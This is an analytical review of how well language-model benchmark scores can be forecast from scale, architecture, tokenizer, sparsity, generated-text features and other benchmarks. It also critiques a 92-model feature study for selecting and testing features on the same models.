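Some training data resembles a benchmark without containing its questions. For example, a developer can include thousands of multiple-choice exam questions or worked arithmetic problems, none of them from MMLU or GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from leakage, in which the model has trained on the test questions themselves. They don't consider it cheating, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

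Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer base models scored higher than older ones on MMLU and GSM8K at the same pretraining compute. Developers could have learned to use compute better in general, or they could have added more training data resembling these tests. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task data and tested them again. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

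Suppose an older and a newer model, trained with the same compute, score 20% and 40% on GSM8K. If they score 50% and 51% after both train on the same set of arithmetic problems, most of the original gap came from the newer model's earlier practice with this type of problem. If they instead score 40% and 60%, the newer model has some other advantage.

Once every model has had the same practice, compute still strongly predicts scores, and the differences between older and newer models mostly disappear. Scores also begin to rise above chance at smaller scales, so part of what looks like sudden emergence comes from small models failing to handle the test format.

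The gains from data features may partly reflect training on test-like questions. Liu and colleagues' models date from 2019 to 2024, when such training probably became more common, and none of their six percentages measures it directly. Their reference category may partly stand in for it, because it includes instruction data along with encyclopedias and textbooks. They also noticed that newer models trained on synthetic data, such as Microsoft's Phi, generate more question words, and that models that generate more of these words tend to score higher on ARC Challenge and Winogrande.

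If the features reflect that, they can still make a forecast more accurate, but a developer shouldn't conclude that adding encyclopedias would raise a GSM8K score. Fine-tuning all 92 models on the same task data and fitting both predictors again would show how much of the gain remains.

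## What architecture and training settings add

Ten of the thirteen all-features forecasts use at least one fact about a model's design or how its developer trained it. The exceptions are the forecasts for GSM8K, XNLI and LogiQA2. Liu and colleagues recorded eleven such facts besides the parameter count.

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately.

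| Feature | What it describes | Forecasts that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Width | How many numbers represent each token | ARC Challenge, 5-shot MMLU |
| Attention heads | How many separate attention calculations each layer makes | 5-shot MMLU, MathQA |
| Feed-forward ratio | The feed-forward part's width relative to the model's | None |
| Positional embedding | How the model keeps track of word order | HellaSwag, Winogrande, ANLI |
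| Layer normalisation | How the model rescales its numbers to keep training stable | ARC Challenge, 0-shot MMLU, TruthfulQA, Winogrande, HumanEval |
| Attention variant | Which tokens the heads can read, and whether heads share stored information | None |
| Activation | The simple curve that the feed-forward part applies to each number | 0-shot MMLU |
| Biases | Which parts of the model add a learned constant | 5-shot MMLU, HumanEval |
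| Block type | Whether a layer runs its parts in parallel or in sequence | Winogrande, LAMBADA |
| Sequence length | How many tokens of text the model reads at once in training | 5-shot MMLU |
| Batch size | How many sequences the model reads before each adjustment | None |

Width and the number of heads partly duplicate the information in the parameter count, N. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters outside its embeddings, so 32 layers with a width of 4,096 give about 6.4 billion. If a forecaster already knows N, width mostly adds information about the model's shape, because a wider model of the same size has fewer layers.

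The number of attention heads is less closely tied to model size. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers cut the heads by a third and made each one larger, which left the parameter count unchanged. More heads aren't necessarily better. When *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) doubled the heads in three attention designs without increasing the memory used to store earlier tokens, the loss went up.

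Liu and colleagues conclude that the features that don't directly describe size have minor effects, although layer normalisation and positional embedding mattered for some tasks.

Block type is one of only two features behind the 28% reduction on LAMBADA, but it may help the trees only because it identifies models from the Pythia and CodeGen families. Both families use parallel layers, and together they supply 28 of the 92 models.

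### Estimates corrected for small-study bias

Liu and colleagues also estimated how many points of accuracy particular design choices add. Noisy estimates are more likely to look impressively large, so an average can exaggerate the effect. To correct for this they used PET-PEESE, a method from meta-analysis:

1. On each benchmark, compare the models that have a design choice with all the others, adjusting for log N and log D. This gives an estimated effect and its standard error.
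2. Plot the effects against their standard errors and fit a straight line (PET), or fit a curve that uses the squared standard errors (PEESE).
3. Read off the effect where the standard error is zero. This is the corrected estimate.

Suppose a design choice seems to add 3 points on one benchmark, with a standard error of 1, and 4 points on another, with a standard error of 2. The average effect is 3.5 points. A straight line fitted to the effects against their standard errors gives a corrected effect of 2.0 points at a standard error of zero. A curve based on the squared standard error gives 2.7 points.

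These are the corrected estimates for the main choices, each based on six benchmarks:

| Design choice | Effect, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary positional embeddings | +1.5 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| Learned positional embeddings | +5.4 | −7.2 to 17.9 |
| RMSNorm | +2.3 | 0.9 to 3.8 |
| Layer normalisation with learned scaling | −1.3 | −2.7 to 0.0 |
| Grouped-query attention | +3.4 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
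| Full attention | +1.1 | 0.2 to 2.0 |

Rotary embeddings encode word order by rotating the numbers that attention compares, so the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens. RMSNorm is a simpler form of layer normalisation that rescales numbers without first subtracting their average. In grouped-query attention, several heads share stored information about earlier tokens, which saves memory.

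The correction is based on a line fitted to six points that come from largely the same models, so their errors are related and the intervals are probably too narrow. Benchmarks with widely spread scores also tend to have both larger effects and larger standard errors, which would look like small-study bias even if there were none.

The attention estimates are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues compare each variant with all the others, so if some do better than the rest, at least one must do worse. But the estimates for grouped-query, full and mixed local-and-full attention are all positive, and the estimate for multi-query attention is exactly zero, so at least one of the four must be too high.

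The choice between the line (PET) and the curve (PEESE) is also unusual. In Liu and colleagues' table, the estimates come from PEESE wherever the line's slope has a p-value below 0.1, and from PET elsewhere. The standard rule is to use PEESE when PET's corrected effect differs significantly from zero. That rule would switch RMSNorm and grouped-query attention to PEESE, which could change both estimates.

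Even a perfect correction for noisy estimates would leave release date as a confounder. Grouped-query attention dates from 2023, so the models that use it are among the newest in a collection that starts in 2019. Newer models also tend to have better data and more training on test-like questions, and adjusting for N and D doesn't remove those advantages.

The 3.4-point estimate for grouped-query attention is especially suspicious because developers adopt the technique to save memory, and there is little reason to expect making heads share information to raise accuracy. The estimate more likely reflects other strengths of the models that use the technique, such as Llama 3.

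Controlled experiments avoid this problem by changing the design and keeping the data fixed. *M3Former* (2026) tests, in four models, a new way of mixing information between layers. Average zero-shot accuracy over ten tasks rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points, but LAMBADA accuracy rose by 2.5 to 3.7 points. With five solved examples in the prompt, three of the models still beat the ordinary transformer by 0.4 to 0.7 points on average, and the fourth fell 0.3 points behind it.

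The new design lowered the loss by only 0.010 and 0.008 in the two mixture-of-experts models. A design change can evidently change LAMBADA scores by several points while barely affecting the loss. This is only one modification, though, and others might affect different tasks.

### Width, depth and the fitted law

Models with the same N and D can differ in shape. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the ratio of width to depth matters little for loss. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) tested shape more widely. They trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, widths of 256 to 3,072, and 3 to 80 layers, and trained each on 350 billion tokens from the same corpus.

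Three of the models have about a billion parameters each but have 8, 18 and 36 layers. At roughly equal compute, the deeper models had higher average accuracy, and the same pattern held at other sizes. Deeper models also had lower loss. A predictor that uses only scale would miss these differences.

A developer might still choose a wide model, because wide models reached a given loss in less computing time. McLeish and colleagues think this is probably because of how they divided the work between processors, so other training setups might favour deep models.

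McLeish and colleagues also converted loss to benchmark scores with the formulas of Gadre and colleagues and Bhagia and colleagues. The scores scattered more widely around the Gadre curve than in Gadre and colleagues' own data, and the Bhagia fit was noisy too. McLeish and colleagues suspect, but didn't test separately, that the variety of model shapes is responsible. If so, shape affects accuracy in ways that loss doesn't capture.

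Scaling laws themselves turned out to depend heavily on which models and checkpoints went into the fit. McLeish and colleagues estimated how the best number of parameters grows with compute:

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{s}$$

They did this in two ways, first by using only the runs with the lowest loss for their compute, and then by fitting the Chinchilla formula:

| Data in the fit | s from the best runs | s from the Chinchilla formula |
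|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Checkpoints up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Checkpoints after 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Runs with half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Runs that end by lowering the learning rate to zero | 0.597 | 0.699 |

For ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.458 means 2.9 times the parameters, and an exponent of 0.799 means 6.3 times. The learning rate matters less than it appears to in the table. The runs with half the rate stopped at 100 billion tokens, so they are only fairly compared with the second row, where the exponents are close to theirs.

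The instability also occurs in models without unusual shapes. When McLeish and colleagues refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' data using only five of the models, the exponent rose from 0.51 to 0.61. A forecast that starts from a fitted loss formula therefore depends on the choice of runs to include.

### Tokenizers

None of the features in the 92-model study describes the tokenizer. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) covers 159 models from three collections built to isolate the tokenizer's effect.

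The tokenizer clearly affected scores. Among 14 models with the same design and training budget, average scores varied by 3.4 to 8.0 points, depending on the language of the test. In another set of models, each with 350 million parameters, scores varied by up to 5.0 points.

Lopardo and colleagues then calculated 29 measures of each tokenizer, such as how many tokens it uses per word, and tested how well each predicted scores. Nineteen gave a statistically significant improvement over predicting from model size alone, but the best raised R-squared by only 0.015. Even with two measures combined, R-squared never exceeded 0.09.

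Noise is part of the reason, because many of these small models score close to chance on several tasks and no feature can predict random variation. But the results were similar when Lopardo and colleagues left those tasks out.

A study of only one collection of models could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. In the collection of 14 models, a measure of whether tokens match natural units of language had a rank correlation of −0.85 with average English scores, but in one of the other collections it had no consistent relationship with scores. The negative correlation was also unexpected, because better tokenizers were supposed to score higher on the measure.

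The tokenizer also affects N, because a larger vocabulary needs more embedding parameters. The 14 models therefore range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters even though the rest of the network is identical. Liu and colleagues count embedding parameters in N, so some of the apparent effect of scale in their data may come from vocabulary size.

### Forecasting loss from the full configuration

Liu and colleagues recorded batch size but not the learning rate or the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, took these settings from the training logs of two open projects. The Marin logs cover runs with different optimisers under many settings. The StepLaw runs all used one optimiser, with the learning rate and batch size varied at each scale.

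The predictor is itself a language model, with 1.7 billion parameters. It takes a run's whole configuration as input, including N, D, width, layers, heads, optimiser and learning rate, and estimates how far the run's final loss will be from a Chinchilla forecast.

They trained the predictor on 3,225 runs of models with up to 430 million parameters. They tested it on other runs in that size range and on 1,109 runs of larger models, up to 1.2 billion parameters. The table shows the mean absolute error in the loss:

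| Method | Marin, same size range | Marin, larger | StepLaw, same size range | StepLaw, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, full configuration | 0.0109 | 0.0168 | 0.0097 | 0.0223 |
| Boosted trees, full configuration | 0.0188 | 0.0325 | 0.0095 | 0.0246 |
| Chinchilla formula | 0.0566 | 0.0240 | 0.0704 | 0.0440 |

Within the training range, the language model's error was more than 80% lower than the Chinchilla formula's. On larger models, it was 30% lower for Marin and 49% lower for StepLaw. The Marin reduction falls to 20% when the comparison uses a separate Chinchilla formula for each optimiser.

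The boosted trees, built with XGBoost like those of Liu and colleagues, had a larger error than the Chinchilla formula on the larger Marin models. But they ranked those runs better, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the formula. Extra features can therefore help a developer choose between configurations even when the predicted losses are less accurate.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Chinchilla formula. Zhang, Wen and Ma fitted it only to the best run at each combination of N and D, then tested it on all runs, including badly tuned ones, for which it will tend to predict too low a loss. A formula fitted to typical runs would probably have done better, so some of the improvement comes from how they fitted the baseline.

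Batch size is useful here, although none of the forecasts in the 92-model study included it. This is probably because the logs contain many deliberately poor settings, whereas developers usually tune a model before releasing it. Batch size may therefore matter a lot in general but explain little of the difference between released models.

Settings also interact. In the Marin logs, raising weight decay to 0.4 or more made results worse with the AdamW optimiser but better with the Lion optimiser, so a forecaster would need to know the optimiser to tell which way to adjust the forecast for weight decay.

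Zhang, Wen and Ma predict loss, so their results don't show how much these settings would improve a benchmark forecast. The logs also cover only two pretraining datasets.

### Sparse models at equal loss

Neither the training logs nor the 92-model study includes mixture-of-experts models, though many leading systems, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, now use this design. In these models, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's sparsity as the share of experts that stay inactive. A model with 2 of 64 experts active has a sparsity of 62/64, or about 97%.

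A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts. The total includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters that process a given token. Training compute is about six times the active count times the number of training tokens, D. A predictor fitted to dense models accepts only one parameter count, N. Using the total would overstate the computation per token, and using the active count would ignore the capacity of the other experts.

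Forecasting from loss avoids this problem for only some tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that, at the same pretraining loss, sparsity made no difference to error rates on language understanding, common sense or world knowledge, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They suggest that this is because sparser models do less computation per token, though they say this needs further testing.

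In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a similar split. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, on 125 billion tokens. On HellaSwag and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, error rates tracked training loss regardless of sparsity. On GSM8K, adding experts kept lowering training loss but eventually reduced accuracy. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active experts did better.

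The same pattern appeared on HumanEval in models with many active parameters. On GSM8K, neither post-training nor taking the most common of 128 answers to each problem removed it. These results agree with the earlier *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), whose main finding was that experts improve memorization more than reasoning.

A shortage of data may explain part of the decline. In Nakamura and colleagues' models of width 1,024, going from 8 experts to 256 raises the expert parameters from about 0.8 billion to 26 billion. With the training data fixed, that lowers tokens per parameter from about 155 to 5. Reasoning accuracy peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, so sparser models might do better with more data. But at the same ratio, models with more active experts still did better on reasoning, so data can't be the whole explanation.

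The models behind the coding result were trained on their Python data four times, which further complicates that result. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data. It also reports that loss on benchmark answers loosely follows validation loss, which is some evidence that loss remains a useful guide. But its models scored near chance on every task except HellaSwag, so its results can't show whether sparsity affects reasoning accuracy.

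Models that take images as input can also reach a lower loss without becoming more accurate. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) increased a related kind of sparsity while keeping average compute fixed. Training loss kept falling, but average scores on ten benchmarks, mostly about images, peaked and then declined.

A forecaster could probably handle mixture-of-experts models by adding total and active parameters as separate features, but we can't tell from the 92 models how much this would help. Other designs, such as Mamba, are harder to describe with the same features because they lack some of the parts those features measure. Mamba has no attention heads or positional embeddings. The Mamba models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared with transformers were also small, with at most about 420 million parameters.

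## What can be learned from the text a model generates

Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data, so the shares of code, books or web text are missing for many of the 92 models. Liu and colleagues instead sampled thousands of texts from each model without giving it a prompt, and used these texts as a rough picture of its training data.

### Why unprompted text should resemble the training data

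A model gets the lowest loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in its data. Suppose a tenth of the training documents begin with the word "import", as many Python programs do. The best probability for "import" as a first word is then 10%. If a program picks the first word at random according to the model's probabilities, about a tenth of the samples will begin with "import". The same argument applies to every later token, given the ones before it:

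$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each kind of text should appear in the samples about as often as in the training documents. This requires a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, the program would square the probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. Three possible first words with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would then have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and rarer kinds of text would nearly vanish from the samples.

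Liu and colleagues note that a model's generated text is only guaranteed to match its training data if the model has learned that data perfectly and infinitely many samples are taken. They took 5,000 to 10,000 samples per model. Small models are also far from perfect, and one odd word early in a sample can make the rest of it less like the training data.

Each sample starts from the token that marks the beginning of a document (or the end-of-text token, if a model has no start token), so the method measures shares of documents, whereas developers usually report shares of tokens. Suppose 90% of a corpus's tokens are in web pages of 1,000 tokens each, and 10% are in books of 100,000 tokens each. The corpus has 900 pages for every book, so even a model that reproduced its mix of documents exactly would start a book only about once in 900 samples. Liu and colleagues kept the published shares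 as separate features alongside those estimated from generated text.

### Sorting and measuring the samples

GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, sorted the samples by answering a series of questions about each:

1. Is the text coherent? Samples that are gibberish, extremely repetitive or a mixture of several documents drop out.
2. Does it contain programming code? Questions and answers about programming count too.
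3. Could it be web content, such as news, a blog, a forum thread or a shop page?
4. Is it a research paper, a patent or a student essay?
5. Is it a book, reference material or a specialised dataset? If none of these fits, the answer can still be "web" or "unknown".

A text goes into the first category that fits, and the instructions for web content are very broad. A short story posted on a blog would probably count as web text, although it reads like a book.

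To check the sorting, one of the paper's authors labelled 300 documents by hand. After removing those that either the author or GPT-4o-mini had marked as incoherent or unknown, 258 remained, and the two agreed on 85.8% of them. Some agreement would happen by chance, especially if most documents are web pages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa is 0.746, which implies a chance agreement of about 44%. GPT-4o-mini therefore achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over chance, which is good for categories this vague. However, the 300 documents came from training corpora, and nobody checked the labels on generated text, which is often stranger and harder to classify.

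Other programs measured style. One counted question words such as "how" and "why" per 100,000 words, and another scored how educational a text was. A parser split each sentence into nested phrases and counted the levels of nesting. "The dog that chased the cat slept" has more levels than "The dog slept." The parser also measured how far words were from the main word of their sentence, usually a verb.

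Bigram entropy measures how varied the pairs of neighbouring words are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In this formula, p_i is the share of pairs that are of type i. Repetitive text has low entropy. If a text has four equally common types of pair, the entropy is 2 bits. If one type makes up 97% of the pairs and the other three make up 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

### How closely the samples match real corpora

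Liu and colleagues compared generated text with actual training data for models trained on three open corpora: the Pile, RefinedWeb and the SmolLM corpus. They ran the same classifier and style programs on both and correlated the results across models:

| Property of the text | Correlation with training data |
|---|---|
| Web share | 0.92 |
| Reference share | 0.83 |
| Academic share | 0.82 |
| Code share | 0.68 |
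| Books share | 0.37 |
| Conjunctions | 0.69 |
| Question words | 0.55 |
| Numbers | 0.45 |
| Imperative words | 0.44 |
| Length in characters | 0.21 |

The samples are a good guide to the share of web text in a model's training data, a fair guide to the share of code and a poor guide to the share of books. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models were trained on only three corpora, so although the published p-values imply about 28 models per correlation, the true web share takes only three values. A correlation of 0.92 mostly means that models trained on corpora with more web text also generate more of it. It doesn't show that the method could distinguish a corpus with 15% code from one with 25%.

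A high correlation also doesn't mean that the shares are right. If the share of code in every model's output were exactly half the share in its corpus, the correlation would still be 1.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on the correlation between a model's whole profile of features and that of its training data, which is typically above 0.8. But unrelated profiles can easily reach that level when one category dominates. For example, one invented corpus has 60% web text, 15% code, 10% academic text, 10% reference material and 5% books, and another has 80% web text, 5% code, 5% academic text, 8% reference material and 2% books. Their profiles have a correlation of 0.99, although the first has three times as much code as the second.

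### Which forecasts use generated text

Six of the thirteen all-features forecasts include at least one property of the generated text:

| Benchmark | Features from generated text | Other added features | Total fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Variation in the educational score | 2 | 0.94 |
| ARC Challenge | Question words | 3 | 0.69 |
| TruthfulQA | Web-like share, largest distance from a sentence's main word, bigram entropy | 2 | 0.46 |
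| MMLU, 5-shot | Average educational score | 5 | 0.43 |
| Winogrande | Question words, share of English | 5 | 0.30 |
| LogiQA2 | Reference-like share, two measures of variation in distance from the main word | 1 | 0.14 |

The last column shows the gain from all the added features together, so how much of it comes from the generated text is unknown. The share is probably large for ARC Challenge, TruthfulQA and Winogrande, because a property of the generated text comes first after N and D in the published list for each. If the lists follow the order of selection, that property was the most useful single addition.

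LAMBADA and HumanEval are not in the table. The 28% error reduction on LAMBADA therefore owes nothing to generated text.

The link between question words and higher scores on ARC Challenge and Winogrande may reflect exam-style training data. One published sample, from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, is a worksheet with a question about how much Mr Black should pay to take his wife and two sons to the cinema, four prices labelled A to D, and more questions in the same style. Qwen2 generated this without a prompt, so its training data evidently included a lot of similar material. ARC Challenge questions have the same format, so question words may be a sign of training on the test task.

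That explanation is less convincing for Winogrande, where a model chooses which of two nouns fits a blank. Newer models trained on synthetic data, such as Phi, generate more question words, so the frequency of these words could instead just indicate that a model is of this kind.

Models whose generated text looks more like web text are predicted to score lower on TruthfulQA. This link is plausible because web pages repeat many popular falsehoods, but the small confirmatory runs gave no real evidence that web text causes lower scores.

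Generated text can also reflect how good a model is. A stronger model tends to write longer coherent sentences with fewer loops, which changes the text's parse depth and entropy even if the training data stay the same. A feature like entropy may then improve a forecast because it reflects the model's ability, much as another test score would. This makes it harder to attribute the gains on these six benchmarks to design decisions.

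### Before and after training

Features of the text a model generates can't be measured until the model exists. A predictor that requires them can estimate a finished model's score or help explain it, but it can't forecast the score of a planned run. A forecast can use the model's documented size, data shares and architecture, because the developer chooses them in advance.

The decision trees were trained on generated text, and a correlation of 0.55 for question words suggests that running the same style programs on the planned corpus would often be a poor substitute. A developer might do better by sampling from a small model trained on that corpus, though Liu and colleagues did not try this.

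Running a benchmark on a finished model is usually simpler than predicting its score from text it generates. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so running it takes less work than sampling and sorting 5,000 texts. Freely generated text is more useful for working out what an undisclosed training corpus might have contained.

Other forecasts rely on different evidence and suit different decisions:

| Evidence | What the forecaster needs | Decision it can inform |
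|---|---|---|
| Planned size, data and design | The plan, and the scores of earlier models | Whether to start a training run |
| Scores of smaller models in the family | At least one finished smaller model | Whether a larger one is worth training |
| Free generations | The finished model's weights | Which training data might explain a score |
| Scores on other benchmarks | The finished model's results on standard tests | Whether to run a further, expensive test |
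| Probabilities given to expert solutions | Next-token probabilities and worked solutions | Which of several finished models to use |

### Scores on other benchmarks

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a model's existing scores can help predict its scores on other tests. Ruan and colleagues summarised scores on eight benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores along which models differ most. Three of these sums, called components, capture about 97% of the variation. One is close to an overall average, one emphasises mathematics and coding, and one mainly reflects programming.

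They then fit an S-shaped curve from the components to the score on a new task:

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)}}$$

S₁ to S₃ are a model's values on the three components, and the remaining coefficients are specific to the task. Because the curve is steep in the middle, a steady improvement in general ability can look like a sudden jump on the new task.

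Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The targets included tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit and removed GSM8K from the inputs, because otherwise the forecast would have been too easy. On all four tasks, forecasts from other benchmark scores were much more accurate than forecasts from training compute.

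They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. Those for GSM8K with ordinary prompting were somewhat inaccurate, but still better than forecasts based on compute. Few other forecasts in this field have been tested with formulas that nobody could adjust after seeing the results.

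Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve to weaker models and used it to accurately predict how GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning on tasks that take many steps. But the inputs included GPT-4's own scores on standard tests, so nobody could have made this forecast before OpenAI trained GPT-4. They also tested the curve on very few models, holding out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

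The method is most useful to people who design tests or prompting techniques. It doesn't require parameter or token counts, so it works for commercial models whose developers don't disclose them. It can also work with few models. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47 when used to forecast how much step-by-step reasoning raises GSM8K scores.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't directly apply to decisions about pretraining, and that they assume no test questions have leaked into the training data. Leaked questions from the standard tests would raise a model's components and make the forecast for a new task too high.

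Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared such forecasts with forecasts from size on a much larger sample. The data cover 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. For each subtask, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, fitted a formula to the lowest 80% of scores and forecast the highest 20%:

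| Predictor | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 3.56 |
| Principal components of the other 18 subtasks | 1.47 |
| Alternative abilities model that also uses size | 1.16 |

The errors are measured on a stretched scale similar to log odds, not in percentage points. Forecasts from the components had smaller errors than forecasts from parameter count on all 19 subtasks. Parameter count was a weak baseline, however, because it leaves out training tokens and most leaderboard models have had post-training. The alternative model's lead over the components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and more than half of it comes from one subtask about the timing of events.

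Kearns argues that the main component is largely a proxy for model size. It must also capture something else, because it forecasts better than size does. In a related analysis in the same thesis, size explained just under half of the variation in the dominant ability.

### Scores of smaller models in the same family

An intermediate case between a planned run and a finished model arises when a developer has already released smaller models built with the same recipe. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 285 models from 170 families and twelve benchmarks. It assumes that four hidden skills produce the scores: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. Each skill depends on N, D and a hidden effect shared by the family, similar to the starting levels that Maia Polo and colleagues had used.

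Its main addition is a measure of uncertainty. The forecast for a larger model comes from a simulation:

1. Draw a plausible set of coefficients for the formula, allowing for the error in estimating them.
2. Draw a plausible value for the family's hidden effect, given the scores of its smaller models.
3. Draw a benchmark score for the larger model from the resulting distribution.
4. Repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

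A developer can make better decisions with a range than with a single number, because a forecast of 60% is much less certain if the range is 40% to 80% than if it is 58% to 62%.

The test models included Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 72 billion. Nearly all of the ranges contained the actual scores, even though most ranges were fairly narrow. The ranges were wider for GPQA and MuSR, on which scores don't rise cleanly with model size. Most of the width came from the scatter of scores around the formula, so estimating the formula's coefficients more precisely would not narrow the ranges much.

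The four skills also grew differently with scale. These are the estimated effects of each unit increase in the natural logarithm of N or D, in units of the spread between families:

| Skill | Effect of log N | Effect of log D |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Instruction following | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.45 |

More training tokens improved mathematical skill more than extra parameters did. Maia Polo and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for the skill behind GSM8K and MMLU, which depended mainly on model size. The two skills differ because the newer one is defined by harder competition problems. Still, neither estimate of the effect of tokens is very reliable, because token counts often vary little within a model family.

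### Probabilities given to expert solutions

A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise a good solution. This is why Patel and colleagues test how well models predict expert-written solutions. They calculate ten measures at each token, such as whether it was among the model's five most probable, and combine each with eight ways of weighting the tokens:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

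The score is a weighted average of a measure taken at each token. Suppose the measure is whether the actual token is among the model's top five predictions, and the model misses only the second of three tokens. With equal weights, the score is 0.67. With weights of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which favour rare words, it falls to 0.55 because the missed token is a rare word.

The "experts" in the main experiment were three strong open language models, and Patel and colleagues kept the models' wrong solutions as well as the right ones. This makes the method easy to apply, but it also means that a model scores better partly by resembling those three.

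To rank 18 reasoning models, they learned how to combine the 80 measures from scores on four benchmarks and then tested the ranking on two others. They repeated this for all 15 ways of choosing the two:

| Ranking method | Average rank correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 |
| Three measures combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 measures combined | 0.81 |

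If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.81 corresponds to ordering about 81% of pairs of models correctly, and 0.36 to about 62%. The method is useful for choosing between finished models when the target test is hard to run, for instance because it needs human graders.

But web-text loss is an easy baseline to beat. A forecaster could also rank the models by their average score on the four benchmarks used to learn the combination, much as Ruan and colleagues might, but Patel and colleagues don't include that comparison. They learned each combination from a random 60% of the models, about 11, but measured the correlation over all 18, so the result only partly tests the combination on models that weren't used to learn it.

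The same measures can also help developers plan a training run. In the ranking of 25 corpora with small models, one measure picked the better of two corpora more than 85% of the time, using models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. But that measure was the best of the 80 on this same comparison, and a developer would have to choose a measure without knowing which corpus was better.

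To predict the outcome of a run already under way, Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and estimated its accuracy at 1.4 million steps. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points with their measure, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. Their measure was the most accurate on only five of the ten. On HellaSwag it was off by 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for loss, but on ARC-Easy it was off by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for loss.

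These estimates also seem to use the measure's actual value at the final step. A developer at step 80,000 would have to forecast that value too, which would add some error. In a separate test on the same model, extrapolating the measures to four times the compute gave an average error of 3% of their range. Hu and colleagues' network doesn't require this forecast, but it needs the first fifth of the run instead of about the first eighteenth.

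## Whether the gain would hold for new models

Liu and colleagues found a smaller error with the added features on all thirteen forecasts, but they appear to have tested both predictors on the same models they used to choose the features. The gain is probably smaller for a model that played no part in building the predictor, and on some benchmarks it may be close to zero.

### Choosing and testing features on the same models

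For each benchmark, the paper describes roughly this order of work:

1. Choose the added features by greedy selection, averaging the error over five random seeds.
2. Fix the resulting list of features.
3. Shuffle the models 50 times. Each time, run threefold cross-validation with both predictors and record their errors.
4. Compare the two sets of 50 errors with a t-test.

In step 3, the trees that forecast a test model's score are trained without that model. But step 1 already used the model's score to decide which features looked useful. Liu and colleagues chose the trees' settings separately inside each training set, but that doesn't stop the feature list from depending on the test models.

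Liu and colleagues almost certainly chose the features and measured the errors on the same models, because they publish one fixed list of features for each benchmark and describe no separate models for choosing it. To avoid this problem, they would have had to repeat the greedy selection inside every training set. With three training sets in each of 50 shuffles, that would have produced 150 lists per benchmark, many of them different.

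An invented example shows how this can produce a gain from features unrelated to scores. Suppose the scale-only forecasts for six models each miss by 2 points, three too high and three too low. An unrelated yes-or-no feature, such as whether the model's name has an even number of letters, has a 1 in 32 chance of exactly separating the high forecasts from the low ones. With 49 such features, the chance that at least one does so is 79%.

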